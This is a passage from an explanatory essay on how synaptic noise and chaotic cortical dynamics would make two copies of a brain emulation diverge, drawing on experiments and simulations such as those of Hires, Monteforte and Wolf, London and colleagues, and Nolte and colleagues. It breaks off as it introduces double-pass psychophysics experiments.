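When researchers show an animal the same stimulus many times, the number and timing of spikes from neurons in its cortex often vary. A common measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. It equals 1 for a Poisson process, in which spikes occur randomly and independently, and 0 if the count is the same every time. Cortical neurons often have a Fano factor near 1 or above. Many neuroscientists have concluded that the timing of single spikes is mostly noise and that the brain must rely on average firing rates.

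Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski reported contrary evidence in 1995. They repeatedly injected the same electrical current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spike times drifted apart across trials. When it fluctuated as natural input does, the neurons fired at nearly the same times on every trial, often within a millisecond. This shows that a neuron can turn its input into spikes reliably. But injecting current into a cell bypasses its synapses, where most of the noise arises. Two copies of a perfectly reliable neuron would still fire differently if the synapses onto them released different vesicles.

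*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) tested neurons whose synapses were working normally. The researchers trained 21 mice to find a small pole with a single whisker. They filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames a second while recording from neurons in cortical layer 4, which receives touch signals.

Over the whole period when the pole was within reach, the neurons' average Fano factor was 6.57, so their spike counts were much more variable than those of a Poisson process. But the mice moved their whiskers differently on every trial. When the researchers counted spikes in 38-millisecond windows after each touch, the Fano factor fell to 1.37. In 10-millisecond windows it was 0.73, and it fell to 0.54 when they compared only touches with similar speed and force. Most of the drop came from aligning the counts with touches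 and shortening the windows, which left out spikes unrelated to a touch.

The result was close to the theoretical minimum, and Hires and colleagues called the responses almost noiseless. But spike counts are whole numbers, so the minimum isn't zero unless the mean is also a whole number. Suppose a neuron fires exactly one spike after half of all touches, and chance alone determines which half. Its spike count has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its Fano factor is 0.5, the lowest possible for that mean. Yet two copies of this neuron with private noise would disagree after half of all touches. The experiment shows that these neurons rarely fire extra spikes and that their spikes follow touches closely, but it doesn't show how often two copies would respond to the same touch in the same way.

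### Differences that pass for noise

Experimenters can mistake an unmeasured difference between trials for noise. If a neuron always fires two spikes when an animal is alert and eight when it is drowsy, a researcher who sees each state half the time but cannot tell them apart will record a mean of five spikes and a variance of nine. The Fano factor, which is the variance divided by the mean, is then 1.8, although the neuron has no noise.

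Real experiments contain many such differences. Hires and colleagues cite evidence that neurons in the visual cortex of alert monkeys vary less when researchers minimise the tiny eye movements that occur while the monkeys look at one spot. They also suggest that slow brain rhythms under anaesthesia could explain why earlier studies of rats found much more variable responses to touch. In their mice, about 71% of layer 4 spikes followed closely after a touch, compared with 24% in layer 5. Layer 5 receives input from many other parts of the brain, so its neurons may have been responding reliably to signals that nobody was recording.

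The variation between repeated trials in one animal probably overstates how differently two copies of an emulation would respond just after copying. The copies would start with the same arousal, eye position and signals from the rest of the brain, so any apparent noise that followed from this shared state would occur in both at once. The same fluctuations could separate them later, once independent noise in each copy had made one drowsier than the other.

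### Whether an emulation needs noise

A programmer could remove synaptic noise by replacing each synapse's random release with its average. A synapse that released a full vesicle at one spike in ten would instead release a tenth of a vesicle at every spike. Copies with the same input would then stay identical on deterministic hardware, even with different random seeds. But the neurons would behave differently than they do with noise. For example, a faint sound might push a neuron's voltage close to its threshold but never over it. Without noise the neuron never fires, but with some noise it occasionally does, most often when the sound is loudest. Experiments have found this effect, called stochastic resonance, in touch receptors and other sensory systems.

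Sandberg and Bostrom would include noise in a brain emulation, and they accept that its strength and its mix of slow and fast fluctuations may matter. They favour pseudorandom numbers, but if these proved inadequate, engineers could attach a device that generates random numbers from quantum events. Random numbers would not be enough if there were "hidden variables", meaning that what looks like noise in the brain actually carried important information. They know of no evidence for this, and think it very unlikely that an emulation would need true randomness.

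Shores is less sure, citing theories that noise supports creativity and quick judgments under uncertainty, such as deciding what to do when a car's brakes fail. He also thinks digital noise might be a poor substitute for the continuous variation of living tissue, which lets neurons try out endless alternative connections as they learn. But the gaps between neighbouring 64-bit numbers are hundreds of billions of times smaller than the 6-microvolt jitter that heat alone produces, and a synapse seems unlikely to benefit from variation finer than those gaps.

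His larger worry is that the brain's 1/f noise is "wild" in Mandelbrot's sense, which implies an infinite variance. This seems a poor description of neurons. A membrane potential stays within a range of roughly 150 millivolts, a synapse can release only a few vesicles at a time, and any quantity confined to a fixed range has a finite variance. The 1/f spectrum is also easy to imitate by adding together many random fluctuations, some changing within milliseconds and others over hours.

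Shores makes a stronger argument when he says that the effects of a random event can persist. If noise behaved like independent coin tosses, averaging over a hundred times as long would make the typical difference between two copies ten times smaller. With 1/f noise, the difference shrinks much less, because the slow fluctuations have too little time to cancel. If 1/f noise arises separately in each copy, it could leave one slightly more excitable than the other for hours. However, slow fluctuations also take a long time to diverge. If the saved state includes them, both copies start with the same values, and a fluctuation that takes a day to change will still be nearly the same in both after an hour.

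### Why duplicated brains cannot share noise

An engineer can give two software copies the same noise by using the same random seed, but nobody could do this for two living brains. Even if Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin began with the same synaptic strengths and membrane potentials as the original, whether a given vesicle fused would depend on the motion of the molecules around it. The twins would breathe different air and lose heat to different surroundings, so their molecules would soon collide differently. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, even two systems in exactly the same state can produce different outcomes.

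A living brain also contains no record of its past random events that someone could replay in another brain. To make an emulation follow a living brain, technicians would have to detect each release as it happened and trigger a release at the same synapse in the program. For 36 million synapses at one spike a second and a release probability of 0.1, they would have to detect 3.6 million releases a second, plus the spontaneous ones. Dennett's technicians would have needed such measurements from all of Yorick to keep Hubert in step for even a second.

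## How chaotic brain dynamics amplify small differences

Noise that is independent in each copy makes the two differ at millions of synapses a second. A rounding error creates a much smaller difference, perhaps only in the last digit of one neuron's voltage. Whether that difference ever matters depends on how fast the brain's dynamics enlarge it.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the time to divergence

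Suppose the states of two copies differ by a very small amount d₀. If their dynamics are chaotic, the difference after a time t is roughly

d(t) = d₀ e^(Lt).

L, the Lyapunov exponent, is the long-run average exponential growth rate of a difference that starts out vanishingly small. When L is negative, the difference shrinks. A network has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has variables, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ. The largest one usually determines how fast the difference grows or shrinks, because an accidental difference nearly always points at least slightly in the fastest-growing direction, and that part soon outgrows the rest.

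Solving the equation for t gives the time a difference needs to grow from d₀ to some final size D:

t = (1/L) ln(D/d₀).

Nobody has measured the exponential growth rate L for a human brain, so this example uses 50 per second purely as an illustration. Differences would then double about every 14 milliseconds. On the scale used here, D = 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated moments of the same brain's activity. A rounding error in the sixteenth digit has a relative size of about 10^−16. The natural logarithm of 10^16 is 36.8, so D would reach 1, and the copies would diverge completely, after 36.8/50, or about 0.74 seconds.

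At this rate, each further decimal digit of precision delays divergence by ln(10)/50 seconds, or about 46 milliseconds. Storing every variable with 34 digits instead of 16 would double the memory and delay divergence by about 0.8 seconds. The value of L matters much more. With L at 5 per second, the same rounding error would take 7.4 seconds to become large, and with L at 500 per second it would take 74 milliseconds.

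The formula applies only while the difference is small, because growth slows and then stops as the difference approaches the level found between unrelated runs.

### Why balanced networks are often chaotic

Many neuroscientists expect positive exponents in the cortex because of two theoretical results. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* (Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani, 2026) describes both. In 1988, Haim Sompolinsky and colleagues studied very large networks of simplified, randomly connected units whose firing rates varied smoothly. When the connections were weak, a change in one unit caused smaller changes in the others and faded away. Once connection strength passed a critical value, the changes amplified each other and the whole network became chaotic.

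In 1996, Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed that chaos arises naturally in balanced networks. A rough calculation shows why neurons in these networks fire irregularly. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 signals in the time over which it adds them up, and each moves its voltage by 1/√1000, or about 3%, of the distance from rest to threshold. If all the signals were excitatory, they would move the voltage about 32 times that distance. When excitation and inhibition balance, almost all of that cancels, leaving a fluctuation of about √1000 signals, or roughly the distance from rest to threshold. The neuron therefore fires when fluctuations happen to push its voltage past the threshold, so its spikes look irregular although nothing in the network is random.

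One spike reaches 1,000 other neurons and moves each of them by about 3% of the distance to threshold. If their voltages are spread evenly over that distance, about 32 of them are close enough to threshold that removing the spike changes whether they fire. Each of those 32 neurons sends signals to 1,000 others.

The same reasoning shows how larger differences grow. If a fraction d of the neurons differ between two copies, each neuron receives 1,000 × d signals that differ. These partly cancel, changing its voltage by about √d of the distance to threshold, so about √d of the neurons differ in the next round. If one neuron in a thousand differs at first, 3% differ after one round, 18% after two and 42% after three. With enough connections per neuron, the rule still holds when only one neuron in a million differs, and the first round then multiplies the difference by 1,000. Smaller starting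 differences grow by larger factors, so the Lyapunov exponent is infinite in the limit of very large networks.

That limit is a mathematical idealisation. The 1996 theory used neurons that are either on or off, so the smallest possible difference in activity is one whole neuron. A more realistic neuron has a continuous voltage, so two copies can differ by a millionth of a millivolt and still fire identically. This changes the answer completely for small enough differences.

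### Irregular networks in which small differences die out

In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated networks of 10,000 to 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In this simple, widely used model, a neuron's voltage drifts towards a resting level, jumps when a signal arrives, and resets when it reaches a threshold. All the connections were inhibitory, and a constant external current supplied the excitation. In the standard case, each neuron received input from about 1,000 others and fired about 10 times a second. Excitation and inhibition were balanced, and the spikes looked as irregular as those in real cortex.

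Yet all the network's Lyapunov exponents were negative, apart from the zero exponent that corresponds to one copy running slightly ahead of the other. With many connections per neuron, the exponents approached −1/τ, where τ, the time over which a neuron's voltage decays, is 10 milliseconds, so L was about −100 per second. Two copies of this network whose voltages differed by one part in a billion would usually come back together, and the difference would shrink below the sixteenth digit in about 0.16 seconds. Researchers call this combination of irregular activity and negative exponents "stable chaos", although it isn't chaos by the usual definition.

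When Monteforte and Wolf deleted a single spike, the network's overall firing barely changed, because the missing inhibition let one extra spike through elsewhere almost at once. But the network's state diverged exponentially from the undisturbed run, at a rate of about 0.9 × Kν, where K is the number of inputs per neuron and ν is the firing rate. For 1,000 inputs and 10 spikes a second, this rate is 9,000 per second, and the two runs no longer resembled each other after a few milliseconds. Monteforte and Wolf call it a "pseudo Lyapunov exponent", because a true Lyapunov exponent describes only vanishingly small differences.

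They explain the two results by picturing the network's possible states as a tangle of "flux tubes", each surrounding one course the network's activity could take. After a disturbance, the activity returns to its original course if the network is still inside its tube, but diverges from it exponentially if the disturbance pushed the network into a neighbouring tube.

The boundary between two tubes lies where two spikes could arrive in either order. Suppose neuron A inhibits neuron B, and both are about to fire. If A fires first, B stays silent. A voltage difference that leaves A first has no lasting effect, but one that lets B fire first adds a spike from B, which can reverse the order of other nearly simultaneous spikes across the network.

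Monteforte and Wolf disturbed the network in random directions and found that the probability of exponential separation followed

P(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/ε_ft),

where ε is the size of the disturbance and ε_ft the typical radius of a tube. A disturbance a tenth of the radius separates the runs about 10% of the time. One equal to the radius does so 63% of the time, and one three times as large 95%. The radius shrinks as 1/(√(KN) ν), so a network with a hundred times as many neurons (N) has tubes a tenth as wide. In an infinitely large network the tubes would vanish, and even the smallest disturbance would cause divergence.

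A single synapse's failure to transmit is also a finite disturbance. The disturbance shrinks as the network grows, at the same rate as the tubes do, so the chance that one failure causes divergence doesn't depend on the network's size. Copies with private noise have millions of disagreements at synapses every second, so even if each had only a small chance of starting a divergence, one would do so almost immediately. Stability could help only copies that share all their noise and differ by something smaller, such as rounding errors. Those copies might stay together far longer than the 0.74 seconds calculated above.

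It is unclear how much of this applies to a brain. The network has no excitatory neurons, and its signals arrive and act instantly. In living tissue, a signal takes a millisecond or so to reach the next neuron and act on it, so a chain of effects cannot run through nine rounds per millisecond. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) developed the mathematics further, calculating the distribution of tube sizes from the spike collisions that mark the tubes' boundaries. It leaves open whether other kinds of network could have many tubes wide enough to tolerate noise. If the cortex were such a network, even private noise might separate copies only slowly, but the experiments on living animals suggest otherwise.

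### One extra spike in a rat

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated how many further spikes one extra spike causes in a living brain. They studied the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers in anaesthetised young rats. They could not watch every neuron that a given cell sends signals to, so they multiplied the average number of neurons that one neuron contacts by the probability that a single incoming signal makes a neuron fire when it otherwise would not have.

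The first number came from earlier anatomical work and was 1,500, give or take 500. For the second, they recorded from 40 neurons in layer 5 and injected small pulses of current shaped like the signals that synapses produce. Each pulse had a barely detectable effect, but over many repetitions the probability of an extra spike rose by 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. Published recordings from connected pairs of neurons gave 0.31 picocoulombs as the average charge that one spike delivers. The probability of an extra spike is therefore 0.061 × 0.31, or about 0.019, and

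1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28.

One extra spike causes about 28 (± 13) more in the neurons it reaches. If each of those caused another 28, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds.

Differences grow if this number is above one and fade if it is below one, so its exact value matters less than how far it is from one. The estimate of 28 could well be too high. The charge of 0.31 picocoulombs corresponds to a voltage change of about 1 millivolt, roughly twice the median of 0.46 millivolts for the common type of connection described earlier. Synapses may also transmit less often in living brains than in the recordings behind the estimate, perhaps a fifth as often. Applying both corrections in full reduces 28 to about 2.6, which would still make differences grow. Doing so probably overcorrects, because a few strong connections pull the average strength well above the median.

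London and colleagues also tested the estimate directly in ten experiments, triggering single spikes in one neuron while a probe with 16 sites recorded spikes from the neurons around it. They had calculated that one spike would briefly raise the firing rate of nearby neurons by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes a second. They measured an increase of 0.03 to 0.065 in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the effect remained detectable for more than 100 milliseconds.

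The differences stop growing because extra spikes in inhibitory neurons prevent spikes elsewhere. As more neurons differ, a cell becomes likely to receive both an extra excitatory and an extra inhibitory signal, which partly cancel. Eventually spikes are lost as fast as new ones appear. London and colleagues calculated that by then a neuron's voltage would typically differ from its undisturbed course by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, several times the effect of a single incoming signal. They note that anaesthesia could have affected their results, but expect it to have changed their estimate of 28 extra spikes only slightly, since neurons in this region respond similarly in awake and anaesthetised animals.

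Later recordings suggest that much of a single spike's effect passes through inhibitory neurons. In a news item about research by James Poulet's laboratory, ECN Berlin reported that a single spike in a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron, provoked no activity in the other pyramidal cells it contacted. It did make one type of inhibitory neuron fire, which then stopped others from firing. This seems to contradict the picture of one spike setting off many more like it, but a suppressed spike makes two copies differ just as much as an extra one does.

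Researchers have run the same test on simulated brains, where they can compare disturbed and undisturbed runs neuron by neuron. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) built a model of the cortex and thalamus based on measurements from several mammals, including the layout of the long-distance fibres between regions. With all noise switched off, the model stayed active by itself. They then changed one spike out of millions, and within half a second the whole network was firing in a completely different pattern.

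*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a newer simulation with about 3.5 million neurons. It covers all 34 areas of one hemisphere in a standard map of the human cortex, though it represents each by a patch of only one square millimetre. Two runs used the same random seed, but one received a single extra spike. The difference reached every area in less than 50 milliseconds. Signals in the model travel between areas at 3.5 metres a second, so they take about 29 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres. The difference therefore spread through the hemisphere about as fast as signals could carry it.

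Those are the times a difference takes to spread everywhere, and it may still be small by then. Measuring how quickly two runs lose all resemblance requires comparing them moment by moment from a common starting point.

### Resuming a piece of simulated cortex twice

The closest thing to a copying experiment is a simulation by Nolte and colleagues, published in 2019 as *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*. It included 31,346 neurons with realistic branching shapes and about 8 million connections, each made of several synapses. The researchers ran the save-and-resume test described earlier from 40 different moments and tracked how far apart the membrane potentials were in each pair of runs.

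More than half of the final distance had built up within 20 milliseconds. To follow the rest, Nolte and colleagues defined a similarity score that equals 1 when the two runs are identical and 0 when they are no more alike than runs from different starting points. Over the first 40 milliseconds, the score for the distance between potentials fell roughly as

s(t) = e^(−t/τ), with τ = 22.7 milliseconds.

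After 22.7 milliseconds, about 37% of the similarity from the common start remained, and after 45.4 milliseconds, about 14% did. The correlation between the potentials fell about twice as fast, with a time constant of 11.5 milliseconds, so two voltages can stop rising and falling together while they are still fairly close in value.

Traces of the common start lasted much longer than they would have under steady exponential decay. At that rate, only about two parts in a hundred million of the similarity would remain after 400 milliseconds, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. But the potentials stayed slightly closer together than in unrelated runs for around 400 milliseconds, and slightly more correlated for around 200. The rate of decay changed continuously, especially in the first few milliseconds, so a single exponential describes only the early part. Some parts of the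 state probably keep traces of the common start for longer than others. For example, a synapse that has recently released a vesicle takes time to replace it, so both copies would start with the same synapses temporarily depleted.

The runs diverged at about the same rate whether the circuit fired irregularly or in large synchronised bursts. Nolte and colleagues produced both kinds of activity by varying the calcium concentration outside the cells, which shifts the balance between excitation and inhibition. They also surrounded the circuit with six others like it, making about 220,000 neurons in all. Neurons near the edge of the original circuit then diverged faster because they received more input, but the overall rate changed little.

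Each neuron's spike count was more consistent between runs than its exact voltage. Over a second, most neurons' counts varied less than they would if spikes came at random. Nolte and colleagues think this is partly because neurons become less excitable after they fire, which evens out their spiking. Two copies could thus have quite unrelated voltages from moment to moment while their corresponding neurons fired about equally often.

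### Runs without noise and runs without feedback

Fresh noise at every synapse would make two runs diverge even if the circuit did not amplify small differences. To separate the two effects, Nolte and colleagues switched off the noise in some runs and the amplification in others.

For the first test, they gave both runs identical random numbers, so the circuit behaved deterministically, and added one extra spike to one run 0.1 milliseconds after resuming. They repeated this with 20 different neurons. The runs diverged quickly, though less quickly than with the noise on. The extra spike also shifted the receiving synapses' random numbers, which could have caused some of the divergence, so they repeated the test with synapses that released a fixed average amount of neurotransmitter. The runs diverged in much the same way.

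Another test used a much smaller disturbance, a current of 1 picoampere that flowed into every neuron for 0.1 milliseconds. In a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, this would change the voltage by about 1 microvolt, less than the jitter that heat alone produces in a real cell. Only 108 of the 31,346 neurons changed the timing of any spike, and most of those spikes moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds. About three neurons fired one spike more or fewer. The first such change came after a median of 257 milliseconds, with a range of 11 to 946 milliseconds. The potentials still ended up nearly as far apart as in the runs with all the noise on.

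The best available evidence suggests that two copies that share their noise but differ by a tiny error could look identical for a quarter of a second or more before a neuron fires in one copy and stays silent in the other. This delay varies widely, so two pairs of copies with equally small errors might diverge at very different times, depending on how soon some neuron comes close enough to its firing threshold.

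To remove amplification, Nolte and colleagues recorded all the spikes in one run, disconnected the neurons so that their spikes could not affect each other, and played back to each neuron the spikes it had received. With the noise on, potentials in two replays still diverged rapidly, but the difference between them levelled off at a lower value than in the connected circuit. With the noise off, an extra spike or the small current pulse caused only a slight disturbance that soon faded. Synaptic noise can therefore separate voltages quickly without feedback between neurons, but feedback pushes them further apart and turns a single brief disturbance into a lasting difference.

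The time constants describe how the last similarities disappear as the difference approaches its maximum, in runs where millions of random events keep adding new differences. A Lyapunov exponent describes how a very small difference grows while it is still small. So 1/22.7 milliseconds, or about 44 per second, can't be treated as the circuit's Lyapunov exponent, even though it is close to the 50 assumed earlier. Private noise would give a time constant of this kind even in a circuit with a negative exponent. Putting 44 into the formula for the time to divergence would give a precise-looking answer about rounding errors that the experiment doesn't support.

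The runs with the small current pulse come closer to measuring an exponent. With L at 50 per second, a difference of 1 microvolt would grow to 5 millivolts in about 170 milliseconds. The first extra or missing spike typically came somewhat later than that, so an exponent of some tens per second would fit. But Monteforte and Wolf's stable network could also show a delay followed by a sudden separation, because the difference stays small until two spikes change order. The delays alone therefore can't show whether a circuit is chaotic or stable with narrow flux tubes.

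### Reliable responses to the thalamus

The circuit behaved differently when it received signals from outside. Nolte and colleagues took spikes that other researchers had recorded from the thalamus of anaesthetised rats while moving the animals' whiskers, and fed them into the circuit through 310 simulated fibres. Every run received identical spikes, although the synapses that passed them on were as noisy as the circuit's other synapses.

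Without this input, the potentials in unrelated runs were barely correlated. With it, their correlation varied between about 0.1 and 0.4, and a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in every run. When Nolte and colleagues resumed the circuit twice in the middle of the stimulus, the overall spike patterns looked nearly the same long after the usual divergence time.

In the potentials, however, the extra similarity that came from the saved state vanished as fast as it had without a stimulus. The two runs ended up only as alike as any other two runs with the same input. So the input made all the runs more similar but did not preserve the extra similarity of a pair that had started from the same state. Two copies of a woman listening to the same song could still have many neurons firing together a minute later, but so could one of them and a copy made earlier who started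 listening at the chorus.

The thalamus supplied only about 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4, 4% in layer 5 and less than 3% in layer 6. To find out how so little input had such a large effect, Nolte and colleagues gave each neuron its thalamic signals but replaced the signals from other cortical neurons with ones recorded without a stimulus. The response became much weaker, and only neurons close to the thalamic synapses fired more reliably than before. The cortical connections that amplify noise also spread the reliable response to the rest of the circuit. Nolte and colleagues do not know exactly how these connections spread it, but signals that arrive within a few milliseconds of each other seem particularly effective.

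How reliably the circuit responded depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Reliability rose sharply as the calcium concentration approached 1.25 millimolar, the level at which the circuit best reproduced activity in living animals. Above that level, the circuit responded in erratic, all-or-nothing bursts. Chemicals that change how alert an animal is can shift this balance, so a drowsy pair of copies might respond less reliably to the same sound than an alert pair.

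### What the simulated circuit leaves out

A human brain has about 2.7 million times as many neurons as this circuit. The test with six neighbouring circuits suggests that adding more cortex would not slow divergence much, and the single-spike test on the simulated human hemisphere suggests that distance would delay it by tens of milliseconds at most. Neither test includes the brain's deeper structures or the slow changes in mood or alertness that could keep some features of two copies alike for hours.

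The circuit is based mostly on data from two-week-old rats, whose brains are still developing. Human synapses seem to have more release sites than rat synapses. Nolte and colleagues modelled synapses as releasing at most one vesicle at a time, and they acknowledge that synapses able to release several at once might be less variable. If human synapses are less variable, copies of a human emulation might diverge somewhat more slowly. On the other hand, most neurons in the circuit lacked noisy ion channels, which could shift spike timing by up to several milliseconds in long nerve fibres.

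The circuit's activity also depends on modeling choices. A steady current injected into every neuron stands in for chemicals and other influences that the model lacks, and both current and calcium were adjusted until the activity resembled that of a living brain. The model of the human hemisphere was tuned in a similar way, by strengthening the connections between areas until most measures of its activity matched recordings best. Near that setting, the network stayed highly active for the whole run with some random seeds and stayed in a low-activity state with others. If real brains were this close to a switch between two such states, private noise might affect much more than the timing of spikes. But the seed in such a simulation can also determine how the network starts, so these runs were not copies in the sense used here.

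None of these models produces movement or speech, and a voltage difference of a few millivolts in every neuron isn't enough alone to predict when two copies would choose different words. London and colleagues argue from their own results that the cortex probably relies on average firing rates over many neurons, because the timing of single spikes is so easily disturbed. If they are right, much of the divergence described here would not show in behaviour for some time.

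### Feedback that may restrain chaos

A brain that amplified every disturbance without limit could not respond consistently to anything, so researchers have looked for mechanisms that hold chaos in check. Borjkhani and colleagues propose one in a model with only three variables. E stands for the activity of excitatory neurons, I for that of inhibitory neurons, and M for a slower "modulatory" drive from the thalamus and from chemicals that affect alertness. They begin with an unusually simple set of equations known to produce chaos:

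dE/dt = −E(1 − I²)

dI/dt = −I(aI² − M²)

dM/dt = M(b − E² − I²).

The constants a and b control the strength of inhibition and of the background drive. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.069 per unit of the model's time, so small differences doubled about every ten time units. About 87% of the tested combinations of a and b produced chaos.

They then added a visual stimulus to the first equation, and a term to the second that makes excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones, as they do in real cortex. They also added a term to the third that pulls M back towards a normal level. The chaotic activity became a regular cycle, and its variance fell by 93%. The additions suppressed chaos in most of the conditions that had been chaotic before. The researchers conclude that the cortex may be inherently prone to chaos that ordinary feedback suppresses.

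The model is too abstract to show that this happens in a brain. Borjkhani and colleagues took their equations from a family originally used for predators and prey, and they say that the terms do not correspond to specific synaptic mechanisms. Chaos in the model depends on the factor 1 − I², which turns negative when inhibition is strong, so inhibition then increases excitation. When they replaced this factor with bounded versions, the chaos disappeared even without feedback. They suggest that the original factor might represent inhibitory neurons silencing each other, but call this speculative. They also note that another group found that slow self-regulation produced chaos in a related model, the opposite of its effect in their own model.

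The time unit has no fixed length in milliseconds, so the exponent of 0.069 can't be used to estimate how quickly copies would diverge. If one unit were 10 milliseconds, about the time constant of a neuron's membrane, a rounding error would take more than five seconds to become large. But that figure would apply to three population averages. Two copies could have matching averages while the neurons within each population were in completely different states, as the steady spike counts in Nolte and colleagues' circuit suggest.

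Noise would still separate copies if their activity followed a repeating cycle instead of being chaotic. If noise pushed one copy slightly ahead on the cycle, nothing in the dynamics would bring the two back into step, and further noise would gradually spread them apart. Without chaos, copies that share their random numbers and differ only by rounding errors could stay matched for much longer. Removing chaos would delay divergence much less in copies with private noise, whose voltages diverged rapidly even in the replay runs, where the neurons had no feedback to amplify the difference.

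## From different neural activity to different thoughts and choices

The membrane potentials of two copies with private noise lose most of their resemblance within a few tens of milliseconds. Neither the copies nor anyone talking to them could notice this directly, but people would notice if one copy said yes and the other said no. How soon that happens depends mostly on what the copies are doing. If someone asks both of them, at the moment of copying, whether a faint smudge is on the left or the right of a screen, they may disagree within a second or so. But they will keep giving the same name however often someone asks for it.

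### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation depends on scale separation. A system has scale separation when its small, fast processes and its large, slow ones differ so much in size, energy or duration that a model can predict the large ones without following the small ones. For example, a model of a laser is accurate even if it includes only the growth and decay of large-scale patterns of light and leaves out the huge numbers of atoms interacting with that light. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones.

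They suggest that the synapse might be the level at which a simple rule for how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the detailed chemistry. They think it less likely that only the activity of minicolumns, small columns of cortical neurons, matters. They accept that emulation would be infeasible if no level of the brain allowed such a simplification.

Scale separation could mean that small-scale noise in the brain doesn't affect the odds of each choice, or that it doesn't affect the choice itself. A die throw meets only the first condition, because tiny details of the throw determine which face comes up but don't change the odds of each face. An emulation could be faithful if the brain met only the first condition. For two copies with separate noise to make the same choice every time, the second, much stronger condition would also have to hold.

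### What one neuron can do to a rat's choice

Sandberg and Bostrom themselves cite evidence against the stronger requirement, an experiment on awake rats with their heads held still that Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht published in 2008. According to *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement and sensation*, researchers first trained the rats to break an infrared beam with their tongues to report electrical pulses in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. Pulses like these activate many neurons at once. Houweling and Brecht then made just one neuron fire a short train of spikes, and the rats responded more often than on trials with no stimulation.

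The effect was small. On average, stimulating a neuron produced a response in about 5% of trials, and Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga (2013), in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, write that the 10 to 15 added spikes can be detected, but not reliably or quickly. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* reports that stimulating single cells in the thalamus had no such effect, while stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex can make a whisker move. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can also help a rat detect a real touch. So one neuron can change what an animal does, although these animals had learned to wait for this kind of event.

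Activating more neurons has a more dependable effect. Mice in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* could detect the activation of about 14 neurons that fired about ten spikes each, or about 140 spikes in all. An earlier experiment with less precisely aimed light put the threshold at about 60 neurons and 300 spikes. In *Propagation of activity through the cortical hierarchy and perception are determined by neural variability*, researchers stimulated between five and 150 neurons at a time in five mice, and the midpoint of the detection curve was 22 neurons.

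Private noise could produce differences not much smaller than these. If 10,000 neurons each fire at random about once a second, each of two copies would fire about 2,000 spikes in 200 milliseconds, and their totals would typically differ by √4,000, or about 63 spikes. That is nearly half of the 140 spikes, ten in each of 14 neighbouring neurons, that a trained mouse can detect. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of noise, because spikes scattered over thousands of neurons are a less distinctive signal than spikes concentrated in a few neighbours.

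A brain can be very sensitive to a few spikes, yet its own fluctuations don't constantly set it off, which is puzzling. Vasquez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wiring, using simulated networks of 2,000 simplified neurons. Networks in which neurons with few inputs had many outputs, and vice versa, stayed in their normal low-activity state at connection strengths that destabilised other networks, yet they could be just as sensitive to outside stimulation. A plausible reason is that the most influential neurons receive little of the network's own activity. It isn't known whether real cortex has this wiring. If it does, an accidental spike would rarely make two copies act differently, but a few neurons would have an outsized influence when their firing differed between the copies.

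### Different spikes, same estimate

A network's spike pattern can also change greatly while what it represents hardly changes. In *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, Boerlin and Denève (2011) imagine a cat that tracks a mouse by sight and sound and must remember the mouse's position when it runs behind a tree. Their simulated network continually estimates that position and how uncertain the estimate is. Each neuron's voltage measures an error in the estimate, and the neuron fires only if its spike would reduce the error.

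When researchers added one extra spike, the timing of every later spike in the network changed. Average firing rates jumped but returned to normal within 10 milliseconds, and the network's estimate of position remained close to the best one possible. The extra spike had pushed the estimate slightly too far, so the other neurons adjusted their firing to compensate. If a neuron failed to spike, a neighbour with a similar role fired instead. Many different patterns of spikes can therefore represent the same position, so two copies of the cat would look behind the same tree even if their neurons fired at different times.

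The network also tolerated random noise in its voltages. At the highest noise level tested, its estimate after half a second of watching was only about 15% less precise than the ideal. But while the mouse was out of sight, errors slowly accumulated. During that time, two copies of this network, each with its own private noise, would therefore remember slightly different positions, and the gap would grow with time.

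Boerlin and Denève built their network to correct errors in this way, so it shows that such correction is possible, but not that the cortex works like this. A second model shows that the result doesn't depend on one design. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, Moreno-Bote and Drugowitsch (2015) simulated a network that infers the causes of what it observes, such as which odours make up a mixture. The network still performed well when they scrambled the timing of its spikes, because the information was in slow changes of firing rate across the whole population.

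A small difference in an estimate matters when it can change a decision. If the mouse is far to the left or right, two slightly different estimates of its position lead to the same pounce. If it is almost straight ahead and the cat must go round one side of the tree, the same difference could send the copies opposite ways. Copies should therefore disagree on hard decisions almost from the start, but keep agreeing on easy ones long after their spikes have become unrelated.

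### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists can't question two copies of a person, but they can ask one person the same questions twice. In a double-pass experiment, a participant makes difficult judgements about a long series of stimuli and then, usually without being told, sees the same series again. For example, the participant might see two patches of random visual noise, like television static, and have to choose the one that hides a faint target. Reynoso, Freed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia* that an observer with no internal noise would give identical answers to identical stimuli.

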